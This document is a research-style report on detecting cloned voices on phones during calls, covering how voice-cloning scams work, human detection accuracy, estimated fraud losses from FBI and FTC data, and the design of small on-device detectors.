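# Real-time on-device detection of cloned voices in phone calls

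## How a cloned-voice call works and what can be checked

Real-time on-device detection of cloned voices uses software on a person's phone to judge, during a call, whether the voice at the other end is machine-made. A cloned voice is machine-made speech that imitates a particular real person. Fraudsters use cloned voices to pose as relatives, employers or officials and ask for money or information. Researchers call this kind of fraud "vishing", short for voice phishing. "On-device" means that the phone does the computing itself and sends no audio to a server.

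*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates one of the first widely publicised cases to 2019, when callers copied a German chief executive's voice to extract a payment from an executive in Britain. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) uses this case to introduce its tests of human listeners. Calls aimed at families work the same way, but copy a voice that only a few people know.

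### From a recording to a ringing phone

To imitate a son's voice in a call to his mother, the caller first needs a recording of him, and a clip from social media may be enough. According to Kamel and colleagues, the amount of speech required has fallen from hours to seconds. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available voice generators. The likeness improved steeply as the recording lengthened from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, and more slowly after that, though the stronger systems kept improving. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 100 public figures from excerpts averaging about 12 seconds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used around four minutes per speaker, but an attacker does not need that much. Background noise, or a second person talking over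 the son, makes the copy worse.

Generators are either text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems. A text-to-speech system uses the sample recording to speak typed words in the target's voice. A voice-conversion system takes live or recorded speech from one person and replaces the voice, keeping the words and much of the timing. A few seconds of the target's speech can be enough for conversion too. The generators Jin and colleagues tested include OpenVoice, which works partly by conversion, although they gave it text rather than live speech.

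Voice conversion and text-to-speech differ more in delay. Jin and colleagues measure speed as a real-time factor, the time a generator needs divided by the length of the speech it produces, and a live call requires a factor below 1. At an illustrative factor of 0.5, a converter that works in 0.2-second slices waits 0.2 seconds for each slice to fill and computes for another 0.1, so the mother hears the voice about 0.3 seconds late, plus any network delay. At the same factor, a text-to-speech system that generates a whole four-second sentence before playing it leaves two seconds of silence. Streaming the sentence in pieces shortens the silence, but a person or program still needs time to decide what to say.

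In an automated call, software generates the caller's words. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal kit, found by the security company Group-IB, whose calling module combines commercial services for speech recognition, language modelling and speech synthesis. A language model plays an invented bank employee named Carolina for the whole conversation. Carolina's voice is synthetic but doesn't imitate a real person, so it isn't a cloned voice in the sense used here, though a voice detector should still flag it.

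Voice conversion suits a human fraudster who wants to improvise. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, from September 2026, retells a post by someone who got a call that sounded like their wife asking for a credit card number, while the real wife was at home. The poster thought the caller was probably using a voice filter, because the replies came too fast for an AI. There is no recording, so this remains a guess.

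Voice generators have a weakness relevant to fake family emergencies. When Jin and colleagues gave them scam scripts full of urgency and fear, the emotion in the voice matched the text less well than it did for neutral sentences, and results varied more between systems. However, an AI model scored the match, and a mismatch may not help someone who is already frightened.

The caller can also use number spoofing, which makes the phone display a number that is not the caller's. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) describes a test of ten staged scams on 3,000 people at a university, without warning them. A spoofed caller ID significantly raised the chance that they would give away their Social Security number. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment that combined a cloned voice with a spoofed number. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person's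 voice was cloned, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. The recipients found it highly persuasive, especially for emergencies such as an arrest or a car accident. Fourteen volunteers are too few to establish a success rate, but this is the closest experiment described here to the mother's situation.

The caller can then feed the copied voice directly into the phone (injection) or play it from a loudspeaker nearby (playback), which adds the sound of the room. Either way, the voice passes through a codec, which compresses speech for transmission and discards part of the signal. Narrowband phone audio keeps frequencies up to about 4 kHz and wideband up to about 7 kHz. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for network equipment and imitates an ordinary narrowband line by sampling the sound 8,000 times a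 second. This removes everything above 4 kHz, including some of the traces that detectors look for, and makes both cloned and real speech sound worse.

### Four questions a defence can ask

By the time the mother answers, she or her phone can check four things.

A voice detector scores the audio for signs that a machine generated the voice, whatever the caller is saying. The score doesn't show whether the call is fraud. Lavan and colleagues point out that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own former voice. A swindler who talks in an ordinary human voice also passes the test.

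A conversation detector judges from the words of a call whether it is a scam, regardless of who or what is speaking. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) sorts what scammers say in Chinese phone calls by technique, with 5,779 labels for impersonating an institution and 205 for impersonating an acquaintance. These labels count utterances in one collection, so they don't show what share of calls uses each technique. Still, they suggest that much phone fraud involves no familiar voice, and a conversation detector can check the words of those calls even when the speaker is human.

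Caller authentication checks whether a call comes from the device, number or organisation it claims to come from. It doesn't analyse the sound, so even a perfect voice clone doesn't help a caller pass. However, a genuine caller using a borrowed phone fails the check, and a thief using a stolen phone may pass as its owner.

Callers usually prove who they are with a shared secret, a word or fact agreed in advance. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw family codewords that a scammer could not easily infer as the only immediate defence. A codeword needs no software, but both people have to remember it, and one of them may be panicking.

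Comparing the voice with stored samples of the son is not a reliable fifth option, because a clone is made to sound like him. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's conventional voice-authentication system would probably accept clones as the customer.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A voice detector gives each stretch of audio a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher values for speech that seems more likely to be synthetic. The phone raises a warning when the score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine voices that the detector flags as synthetic, and the miss rate is the share of synthetic voices that it fails to flag. The table works through an example with an invented detector and 100 genuine and 100 synthetic calls.

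| Threshold | Genuine calls flagged | Synthetic calls not flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 1% | 24% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. At 0.5 the two rates are equal, here at 6%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like it because it summarizes the trade-off in one number. Banerjee and colleagues report an EER of 5.05% on simulated narrowband calls, so at the threshold where the rates are equal, about 5% of genuine voices would trigger a warning and about 5% of synthetic ones would go undetected.

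The EER is of limited use for choosing a product. Testers find the EER threshold after the test, using the correct answers, but a phone has to use a threshold fixed in advance. Products also don't have to operate at the EER threshold. Banerjee and colleagues' system, for example, logs, challenges or drops a call at false alarm rates that the operator chooses. The table also assumes that half of all calls are synthetic. In practice the share is far smaller, so a smaller proportion of warnings are correct even if both error rates stay the same.

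### How well people do unaided

Listeners can be scored in the same way, since they also make false alarms and misses. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies, many of which reported human accuracy between 60% and 80%. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error people make, so it helps to measure false alarms and misses separately.

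*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest audio test to date, an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 generators. Barrington and colleagues had 300 people judge clips of 220 speakers and their ElevenLabs clones. Lavan and colleagues also used ElevenLabs clones, with 50 listeners in each experiment. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 28 native speakers of Spanish; the table gives their results for Spanish clips. If a person only guesses, their miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 100%, however often they guess "fake", so the last column shows how well listeners could tell real clips from fake ones.

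| Study | Synthetic voices missed | Genuine voices called synthetic | Sum (100 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 28.8% | 35.9% | 65 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 39.2% | 32.6% | 72 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58% | 38% | 96 |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 70% | 28% | 98 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, interviews | 28.9% | 22.5% | 51 |
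| López-Jareño and colleagues, audiobooks | 48.6% | 37.4% | 86 |

The results vary for some fairly plain reasons. The game included many older generators. Müller and Choong report that people missed 38.7% of the clips from commercial generators, almost exactly the figure of Barrington and colleagues. Lavan and colleagues stripped breaths, clicks and hesitations from both human and cloned clips, which removed much of what people listen for. Spontaneous speech is easier to judge than reading aloud, and longer clips are easier than short ones. Both differences help the mother, who is having a conversation. But unlike her, participants in these tests knew that some voices were artificial, and most heard cleaner audio than a phone delivers.

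Müller and Choong found that people's accuracy on fakes had barely changed since a 2021 round of the same game, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while their accuracy on genuine voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They interpret this as a loss of trust in real speech, but the genuine clips came from different collections in the two rounds, which may explain part of the drop. A machine detector run alongside the game got 94.5% right, but on clips that had not been through a phone line.

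In two small studies, listeners seem to do worse than in the table. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam openings to 22 people, who judged 37.5% of them correctly. The study used only two human speakers and two stock voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the suspicious parts of a recording. They scored below chance on fully synthetic speech, but each fifth of a second was scored separately, so a listener who correctly distrusted a whole clip but marked only one word would be counted wrong for most of it.

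The mother would more naturally ask whether the caller is her son. Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 304 people whether two recordings were of the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. The typical listener matched a clone to the real speaker in 83% of trials, but rarely mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person. In Tang and Groh's study of 1,290 listeners, clones were accepted only 59% of the time. However, those listeners accepted two genuine recordings of one person just 69% of the time, ten percentage points more often than clones.

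Evidence on whether knowing a voice helps people detect a clone is thin and conflicting. López-Jareño and colleagues found no significant benefit from knowing a celebrity's voice (76.7% correct against 73.9%), but they cite an earlier survey in which familiarity raised accuracy from about 50% to about 80%. In one experiment reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, people who knew a professor recognised the professor's clone as a clone in only 37% of cases. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, suggests that familiarity may help, since participants gave lower similarity scores to voices of people they knew, perhaps because they compared them more exactly. Results for celebrities and professors are a poor guide to how well parents would detect a clone of their own child's voice.

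Practice does little to help people recognize AI voices. Players of the game were shown the right answer after each round, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to AI voices after brief training, but their answers got no better.

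### Whether people do what an AI caller asks

Failing to spot a synthetic voice does no harm until the listener acts on the request. Banerjee and colleagues argue for automatic detection by citing an experiment in which compliance with AI callers exceeded 36% in emotional scenarios and listeners identified AI voices about 70% of the time. The experiment comes from *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), and both figures need some explanation.

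*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's summary of its study, describes an experiment in which 4,100 American adults were randomly assigned to one of 37 conditions. The conditions covered five scams: a MasterCard call, a Gmail call, a request for a donation, a police call about a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. The study tested six AI voice models against human voices. The team also conducted twelve interviews.

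The highest figure, 36.1%, was for the scam with the sister, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone. It includes people who answered "unsure" as well as those who answered "yes", and the average over all five scams was 16.5%. The recordings were ready-made, so participants did not hear their own sister's voice. The figure therefore reflects how persuasive the story and its delivery were, in a survey where nobody stood to lose money. A donation appeal read by a human reached 32.6%. These results don't show how much a voice the victim knows would add to the same plea, which is what matters most to a family.

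Participants labelled 70.3% of AI voices correctly, but they recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they suspected most callers, human or AI. The two error rates, as defined in the table above, add up to between 84 and 105, close to the 100 that guessing would give.

How persuasive the caller seemed best predicted whether listeners complied, regardless of whether they thought the voice was a person or a machine. So some people may still be willing to pay even after their phone correctly warns them that the voice is synthetic.

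Heiding and colleagues see the low cost of AI calls as the main danger. They estimate that a human caller paid American wages loses $27 an hour, while three of the six AI models would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would take about $16,120 of an engineer's time, and the most profitable model would have to make calls nonstop for 226 days to recover that. These figures would be different for a call centre in a country with lower wages or a criminal who rents a finished kit.

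## Estimating the losses a voice detector could prevent

A voice detector can prevent only the losses that occur during phone calls in which the other voice is synthetic. Nobody publishes a figure for these losses, but American agencies publish totals for much broader kinds of fraud. A usable estimate based on those totals has to exclude scams that never involve a phone call and calls in which the other voice is human.

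### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The table shows the most relevant types of crime.

| Complaints mentioning AI | Reported loss | Share of AI losses | Share of all losses |
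|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $893m | 100% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $632m | 71% | 3.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30m | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| Tech support | $19m | 2.2% | 0.09% |
| Confidence and romance | $19m | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| Government impersonation | $7m | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Distress scams | over $5m | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The types listed in the FBI's full breakdown add up to about $799 million and 13,496 complaints, which leaves $95 million and almost 9,000 complaints in the FBI's total without a type. The shares above are therefore approximate.

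Investment fraud accounts for seven of every ten dollars lost, and a phone detector could probably prevent very little of it. The FBI describes swindlers who use AI to write thousands of different-looking conversations and to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive seems to endorse a scheme. The voice in such a video may well be cloned, but software that analyses phone calls never receives it. IC3 also applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so a complaint from someone who put their savings into a fake "AI trading" fund would qualify even if the swindlers typed every message themselves.

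Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send a payment. Cloned voices have a clearer role in this kind of fraud, and the 2019 call in a German chief executive's voice also sought a payment. The FBI lists voice cloning and AI-written emails as ways to request a transfer but doesn't report them separately. Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, with an average loss of about $224,000, so a few successful phone calls could account for much of the $30 million.

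In a distress scam, the caller sounds like a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The FBI classifies this as confidence and romance fraud and describes it as a use of voice cloning. Victims claimed losses of just over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,200 reported to IC3. The FBI does not say that every caller used a clone, and scammers were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone voices. It's also unclear whether the $5 million covers only complaints that mention AI.

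IC3 also collects reports of internet crime specifically. A grandmother who hands cash to a courier after an ordinary phone call may not think of it as an internet crime, so she may report it only to the local police, or to nobody.

### Impostors, phone calls and relatives

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects reports of fraud by any route, including the telephone. The losses reported for 2025 came to $15.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). This total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes some of the same complaints.

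Impostors took $3.5 billion of the total. The FTC received more than a million reports about them, although roughly four in five people who reported an impostor had lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), and the median loss among the others was $700. Most of the money went to impostors who did not need to clone a voice. The FTC attributes nearly $1 billion to criminals posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. A caller claiming to be from "the fraud department" needs to sound calm and professional, but does not need to imitate a particular person, because the victim has never heard the real employee.

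The FTC figures give a rough limit on losses to scammers who pose as relatives. One of the agency's consumer pages puts romance scam losses at $1.48 million, which must be a misprint for billion, because the FTC counts $298 million in romance losses from social media alone. If romance scams belong to the impostor category, as the page implies, then business, government and romance impostors account for about $3.4 billion of the $3.5 billion. That leaves roughly $100 million for every other kind of impostor, including fake relatives. Because all these figures are rounded, the remainder could easily be half or double that.

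Complaints to Fraud.org, a consumer site, also suggest that impersonation of family or friends is a small category of fraud. *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) ranks it eighth, with 1.62% of complaints and a median loss of $434, against $30,000 for investment scams. Some of these impostors don't phone, since a criminal who takes over someone's social media account can write to that person's friends instead.

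Contact method offers another way to narrow the total. Social media had the largest reported losses, $2.1 billion, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Phone calls accounted for 11% of the loss reports that named a contact method, and for $1.1 billion of the losses, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). But the five main methods account for only $5.5 billion of the $15.9 billion total, because many reports named another method or none. If the remaining losses were divided among the five methods in the same proportions, phone fraud would total about $3.2 billion.

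The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) gives a median phone fraud loss of $2,210 for people aged 60 and over in 2024, compared with $650 for fraud that began on social media. For people over 80, phone calls led to higher total losses than any other contact method. Among older people's reports of losing money to a phone scam, 40% involved a fake business, 23% a fake government agency and 15% a prize or lottery. Scams that impersonate relatives fall within the remaining 22%, along with all other types.

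South Korean police count voice phishing separately, so their figures are a useful comparison. They recorded losses of KRW 854.5 billion in 2024 and KRW 642.1 billion in the first half of 2025, three-quarters of the previous year's total. At about 1,400 won to the dollar, the 2024 losses come to roughly $610 million, or $12 for each of the country's 52 million people. The FTC's $1.1 billion is about $3 per American, and the extrapolated $3.2 billion about $9. The Korean figure may be higher because Koreans lose more to phone fraud, or because more of their losses are reported to the police and categorized correctly. All these totals combine calls using human and synthetic voices, so they indicate the size of phone fraud but not how much of it involves cloning.

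### Miscounting the clones

Victims can report a cloned voice only if they know the voice was cloned. Listeners often missed synthetic voices even in the tests described earlier, and people who paid must have missed them more often, because those who recognised the voice as artificial mostly hung up.

Whether a victim later suspects a cloned voice depends on the scam. The mother eventually speaks to her real son and learns that the caller was someone else. She still has to guess whether she heard a clone or a stranger crying into a bad line, and after years of news stories about voice cloning, she may well guess that it was a clone. A man who moved his savings on the instructions of a fake bank employee finds out that the bank never called him, but he has no reason to ask whether the employee was a person. So the $5 million could include losses to human actors as well as leave out losses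 to clones.

The FBI draws a stronger conclusion about investment fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. It says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if most of the swindlers had used no AI. Some undercounting is very likely, but these two figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

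There is also no trend data on which to base an estimate. The FBI did not record AI as a separate label in 2023 or 2024, so its data would not yet show a rise in cloned-voice fraud.

### Correcting for fraud that nobody reports

Most fraud victims never tell a public authority, so analysts often multiply reported losses to account for the unreported ones. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a multiplier of 7.1, based on a survey in which 14% of fraud victims had gone to the police. The federation's July update applies the same multiplier to the losses in FBI complaints involving AI, which raises the total from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

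The 14% rate comes from a US government survey about fraud in 2017 and is a poor fit for losses reported to IC3. Victims in the survey lost $1,090 on average, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, while people who reported a loss to IC3 in 2024 had lost an average of $64,782. People who lose more are presumably more likely to report it, in which case multiplying reported dollar losses by 7.1 overestimates the total. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this problem but uses the rate because it has no better one.

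Another error has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. The survey measured reports to the police, but the multiplier is applied to reports made to an FBI website. A victim who told only the local police counts towards the 14% but may be missing from the FBI's total.

Even the number of victims is uncertain. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), the full report on that survey, estimated that 3.0 million adults had suffered personal financial fraud in a year. An FTC survey covering the same year found about 40 million, according to Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017*. The FTC's broader definition, which included frauds such as fraudulent weight-loss products, explains some of the thirteenfold difference. Counting more small frauds produces more victims and a lower reporting rate, which leads to a larger multiplier being applied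 to the large losses.

The FTC has a better method, though it has the same weakness. A researcher took the customer records from nine of its enforcement cases and checked which customers had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. Applying these rates to the 2024 reports raises the total from about $12.8 billion in reported losses to an estimated $195.9 billion, a multiplier of about 15. The FTC has told Congress that the cost could be that high.

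However, none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the reported money. Applying the 6.7% rate to these larger losses produces about $176 billion of the $195.9 billion. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, the total would be $31.3 billion and the multiplier about 2.5. The FTC calls this assumption very conservative, and it is, since some people surely don't report large losses either.

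The table applies several of these corrections to the FBI's figure of $5 million for distress scams. The Consumer Federation of America cites, for comparison, the rates from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and from a former head of IC3.

| Basis of the correction | Multiplier | Distress scams, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, all losses of $10,000 or more reported | 2.5 | $12m |
| Pew survey, 26% of people who lost money online told police | 3.8 | $19m |
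| Consumer Federation of America, 14% | 7.1 | $36m |
| Former IC3 head, 10% to 12% | 8.3 to 10 | $42m to $50m |
| FTC, measured rates extended to large losses | 15 | $77m |

The Consumer Federation of America calls its result a minimum, but two of these rows are below it. The multiplier for scams in which the caller poses as a relative might be at the higher end, because the typical loss is small and people are least likely to report small losses. This applies more to the number of victims than to the money lost, because most of the money probably comes from a few large losses here too.

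None of the multipliers in the table accounts for clones that victims failed to recognise. Multiplying the AI complaints by 7.1 assumes that AI plays the same part in unreported fraud as in the complaints that mention it. There is no clear sign of a better national figure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the FBI disagreed with its recommendation to produce a government-wide estimate of scam losses.

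### A low and a high estimate

The estimates below are for the United States over one year at 2025 levels. They assume full adoption, with a voice detector running on every victim's phone, which no phone maker could promise.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Callers posing as relatives | $5m, half with a clone: $2.5m | $100m, all with a clone: $100m |
| Business email compromise mentioning AI | none | $30m, all through cloned calls: $30m |
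| Other phone fraud | none | $3.1bn, a tenth with a synthetic voice: $310m |
| Reported losses within reach | $2.5m | $440m |
| Correction for under-reporting | none | 2.5 times: $1.1bn |
| Losses that a warning prevents | a quarter: $0.6m | 80%: $880m |

The low estimate, about $600,000, starts with the FBI's figure for losses to distress scams and assumes that half the callers were human. It also assumes that the detector flags three-quarters of cloned voices and that one in three people who see the warning keep their money. The last assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, because some people seem willing to comply with a caller they believe is a machine.

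The high estimate of $880 million uses the FTC remainder for relatives and the extrapolated figure for phone fraud, minus the $100 million already counted. It assumes that the detector flags 90% of synthetic voices and that 90% of people act on the warning in time. The correction is the FTC's cautious multiplier of 2.5 rather than 15, because the larger one depends heavily on losses of a size that nobody has studied. Using 15 would raise the estimate above $5 billion.

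The least certain number in the table is the one-tenth share of bank impostors, prize callers and similar scammers assumed to speak through a voice generator, as the automated "Carolina" does. This share is a guess. If the true share were one in a hundred, the high estimate would fall to about $320 million, and if it were half, the estimate would rise to about $3.4 billion. Someone could measure the share by recording calls to decoy phone numbers and testing the voices, which would improve the estimate more than further work on reporting rates.

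Both estimates also assume that fraudsters won't change their methods. Once many phones flag synthetic speech, gangs can return to human callers for scams that don't depend on a familiar voice. They would lose the low labour costs that make AI calls attractive, but many victims would still pay. Scams that imitate a relative are harder to carry out with human callers, because a stranger's voice is less convincing than a clone of the relative's.

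Proportions may be more useful to a buyer or regulator than dollar amounts, because a correction that applies equally to all fraud doesn't change them. A voice detector on every phone could affect about 0.01% of the FBI's total reported losses under the low assumptions and about 2.8% of the FTC's under the high ones.

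## Building a voice detector that runs on a phone during a call

The estimates above assume a detector on every phone. Such a detector has to capture the caller's audio, find the speech in it, split the speech into windows, extract features from each window, score them, smooth the scores and warn the user. Most of these steps involve a tradeoff between accuracy and time, memory or battery use. Access to the caller's audio depends mainly on who controls the phone's software.

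### Getting the caller's audio

Ordinary apps can't capture the other party's voice on a cellular call. Android reserves that permission for software that comes with the phone, and Apple gives outside developers no access to the call's audio. On both systems, apps that carry their own internet calls do have access to the audio, because they receive and play it themselves.

Phone makers have the easiest access to call audio. Samsung built its scam detector into the Phone app that comes with Galaxy phones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*. The Korean carrier KT offers its app, Whowho, to Android users on any network, but they must also install a second app, Whowho Call Recording, probably because Whowho can't capture the audio on its own.

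LG Uplus, another Korean carrier, built its detector into its dialler, ixi-O. ixi-O came out on iPhones in November 2024 and on Galaxy phones in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for 6 Million ixi-O Users*. A carrier can route calls through its app as internet audio, which would explain how ixi-O can access call audio on an iPhone.

To use a carrier's dialler, people have to switch calling apps and may need a newer phone. ixi-O required an iPhone 14 or later until an update in December 2024 extended support to the iPhone 12 and later. LG's *‘익시오’, 아이폰12 이상으로 적용 단말 확대* (2024), which announced the update, also reported that about two-thirds of users were in their twenties and thirties, a group that probably doesn't include the mother in the running example.

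In *A Real-Time AI-based Framework for Vishing Detection*, Jia, Nussbaum and Alt (2026) found another way to access calls on iOS, by turning a virtual assistant into an agent that transcribes the call and looks for signs of a scam. On 96 real and synthetic calls, its analysis of meaning was 91.7% accurate. However, the agent detects suspicious conversations rather than cloned voices, and words remain recognisable in audio too poor to preserve the traces of a voice generator.

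The developer must also decide which calls to check. Samsung analyses only calls from unknown numbers. Financial News reported in December 2025 that the Korean carrier SK Telecom skips saved contacts and registered business numbers. Skipping these calls saves battery and avoids false alarms about friends, and it does little harm if the detector is meant to catch fake bank employees. But it would be a serious mistake if the detector is meant to catch cloned voices of relatives, because a caller who spoofs a relative's number appears to be a saved contact.

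### Finding the speech and choosing a window

Much of a call is silence, and the phone's owner is talking for much of the rest. If the app receives the two sides of the call separately, it can ignore the owner's side and look for speech only on the other.

Measuring loudness takes less computing than any other way of finding speech in a call. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a system in which the caller's phone adds an inaudible mark to the voice and the receiving phone looks for it. Both phones skip any short stretch of sound below a set loudness, which saves computing and keeps silence from biasing the result. But a loudness threshold lets through other loud sounds, such as a car horn, and may cut out a caller who whispers. LG Uplus uses a separate AI module to find speech, according to *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection*, a case study from the GSMA,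 the mobile operators' trade association.

Discarding silence can also remove evidence that a voice is cloned. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a real microphone adds faint noise to a recording, while a generator's output may be too clean. Silence in phone calls contains less of this evidence, because many codecs send almost nothing during pauses and the receiving phone fills the gap with artificial noise.

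The app collects the speech in a buffer. In *Ultrasound Watermark*, the software waits until the buffer is full, processes it, drops the oldest part and adds new sound at the end. With a two-second buffer that moves forward by half a second, the first score comes after two seconds of speech and another follows every half second. The model processes each moment of speech four times, so it must get through two seconds of audio in under half a second, a real-time factor below 0.25.

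In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much speech a detector needs, aiming to catch a scammer at the opening "Hi". They trained a small neural network on about 640,000 real and 1.19 million fake utterances, including versions with 30 kinds of transmission damage. They then tested it on one collection under six conditions. One was clean audio, and the other five combined six codecs with increasing rates of packet loss, in which pieces of the sound never arrive. For comparison, they retrained nine older detectors on the same data.

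| Speech per decision | EER, clean audio | EER, heaviest packet loss | EER, average of six conditions | Best older detector, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.70% | 4.95% | 3.44% | 4.52% |
| 1 second | 1.25% | 2.46% | 1.50% | 2.74% |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.53% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 1.70% |
| 2 seconds | 0.24% | 0.78% | 0.36% | 0.99% |

Waiting another second and a half cuts the errors almost tenfold. The delay is acceptable for most scams, since victims don't transfer money during the greeting. The half-second version is more useful when a caller gives only short answers. It also works better when the caller uses a clone for one sentence and then hands over to a human posing as a lawyer, because a long window would mix the two voices.

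The network is small enough for a phone, with about 1 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for half-second windows and 2.1 million for two-second ones. However, Shi and colleagues ran it on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not a phone. Their reported real-time factors of 0.38 for the shortest windows and 0.10 for the longest both work out to about 0.2 seconds of computing per window. A phone might take longer, and would have to keep running the network throughout the call without draining the battery.

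### Small spectrogram models and large speech models

The small network's input comes from a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The software condenses the grid into a few dozen numbers per moment, and the developer chooses how to space the frequency bands. Shi and colleagues got their best results with mel bands, which imitate human hearing by being narrow at low frequencies and broad at high ones. With evenly spaced bands, the average EER on half a second of speech rose from 3.44% to 5.33%.

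Banerjee and colleagues avoid mel bands because these bands blur the high frequencies, where many generators leave traces. The two teams used different data and models, so neither result refutes the other. But phone calls carry few of those high frequencies, which favours mel bands in a phone detector.

A large self-supervised speech model has already learned a lot about speech by predicting hidden parts of the sound in a huge collection of unlabelled recordings. A developer can then run real and fake clips through it and train a simple classifier on the features it produces. But such models can have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, which makes them hard to run on a phone.

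Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, shortened one of these models to fit into a browser plug-in for journalists. They started with a version of Wav2Vec2 that has 24 layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on its features using one collection of real and fake speech, then tested it on six others. The average EER was 35.2% at the first layer and fell to 8.4% at the seventh. It then rose, fell again to 8.8% at the twenty-first and reached 16.9% at the last, so they kept only the first seven layers.

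One explanation, from earlier work that Pascu and colleagues cite, is that the lower and middle layers preserve small distortions in the sound that later layers lose. The choice of layer seven is less certain than the averages suggest, because the team made it using the same six collections on which it reports the result. On one of the six, the EER was 17.2% at layer seven and 4.6% at layer twenty-two.

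The table shows how the shortened model compares with others trained on the same collection.

| Detector | Parameters | EER on the training collection's own test | Average EER on six other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT | 0.4 million | 1.2% | 27.0% |
| RawNet2 | 25 million | 4.1% | 23.9% |
| Wav2Vec2, all 24 layers | about 310 million | 2.8% | 16.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 with the AASIST classifier | 317 million | 0.2% | 11.3% |
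| Wav2Vec2, first 7 layers | 101 million | 0.8% | 8.4% |

RawGAT is also one of the older detectors in the "Hi!" study, where its average EER on two seconds of speech was 1.02%. Its EER on other collections was 27%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Shi and colleagues trained it on far more data, including audio damaged in transmission. Still, the gap is a good reason not to expect the "Hi!" network to repeat its 0.36% on real calls. Nobody has published a result for that network on Pascu and colleagues' six collections, though testing it there would be the fairest way to choose between the two designs.

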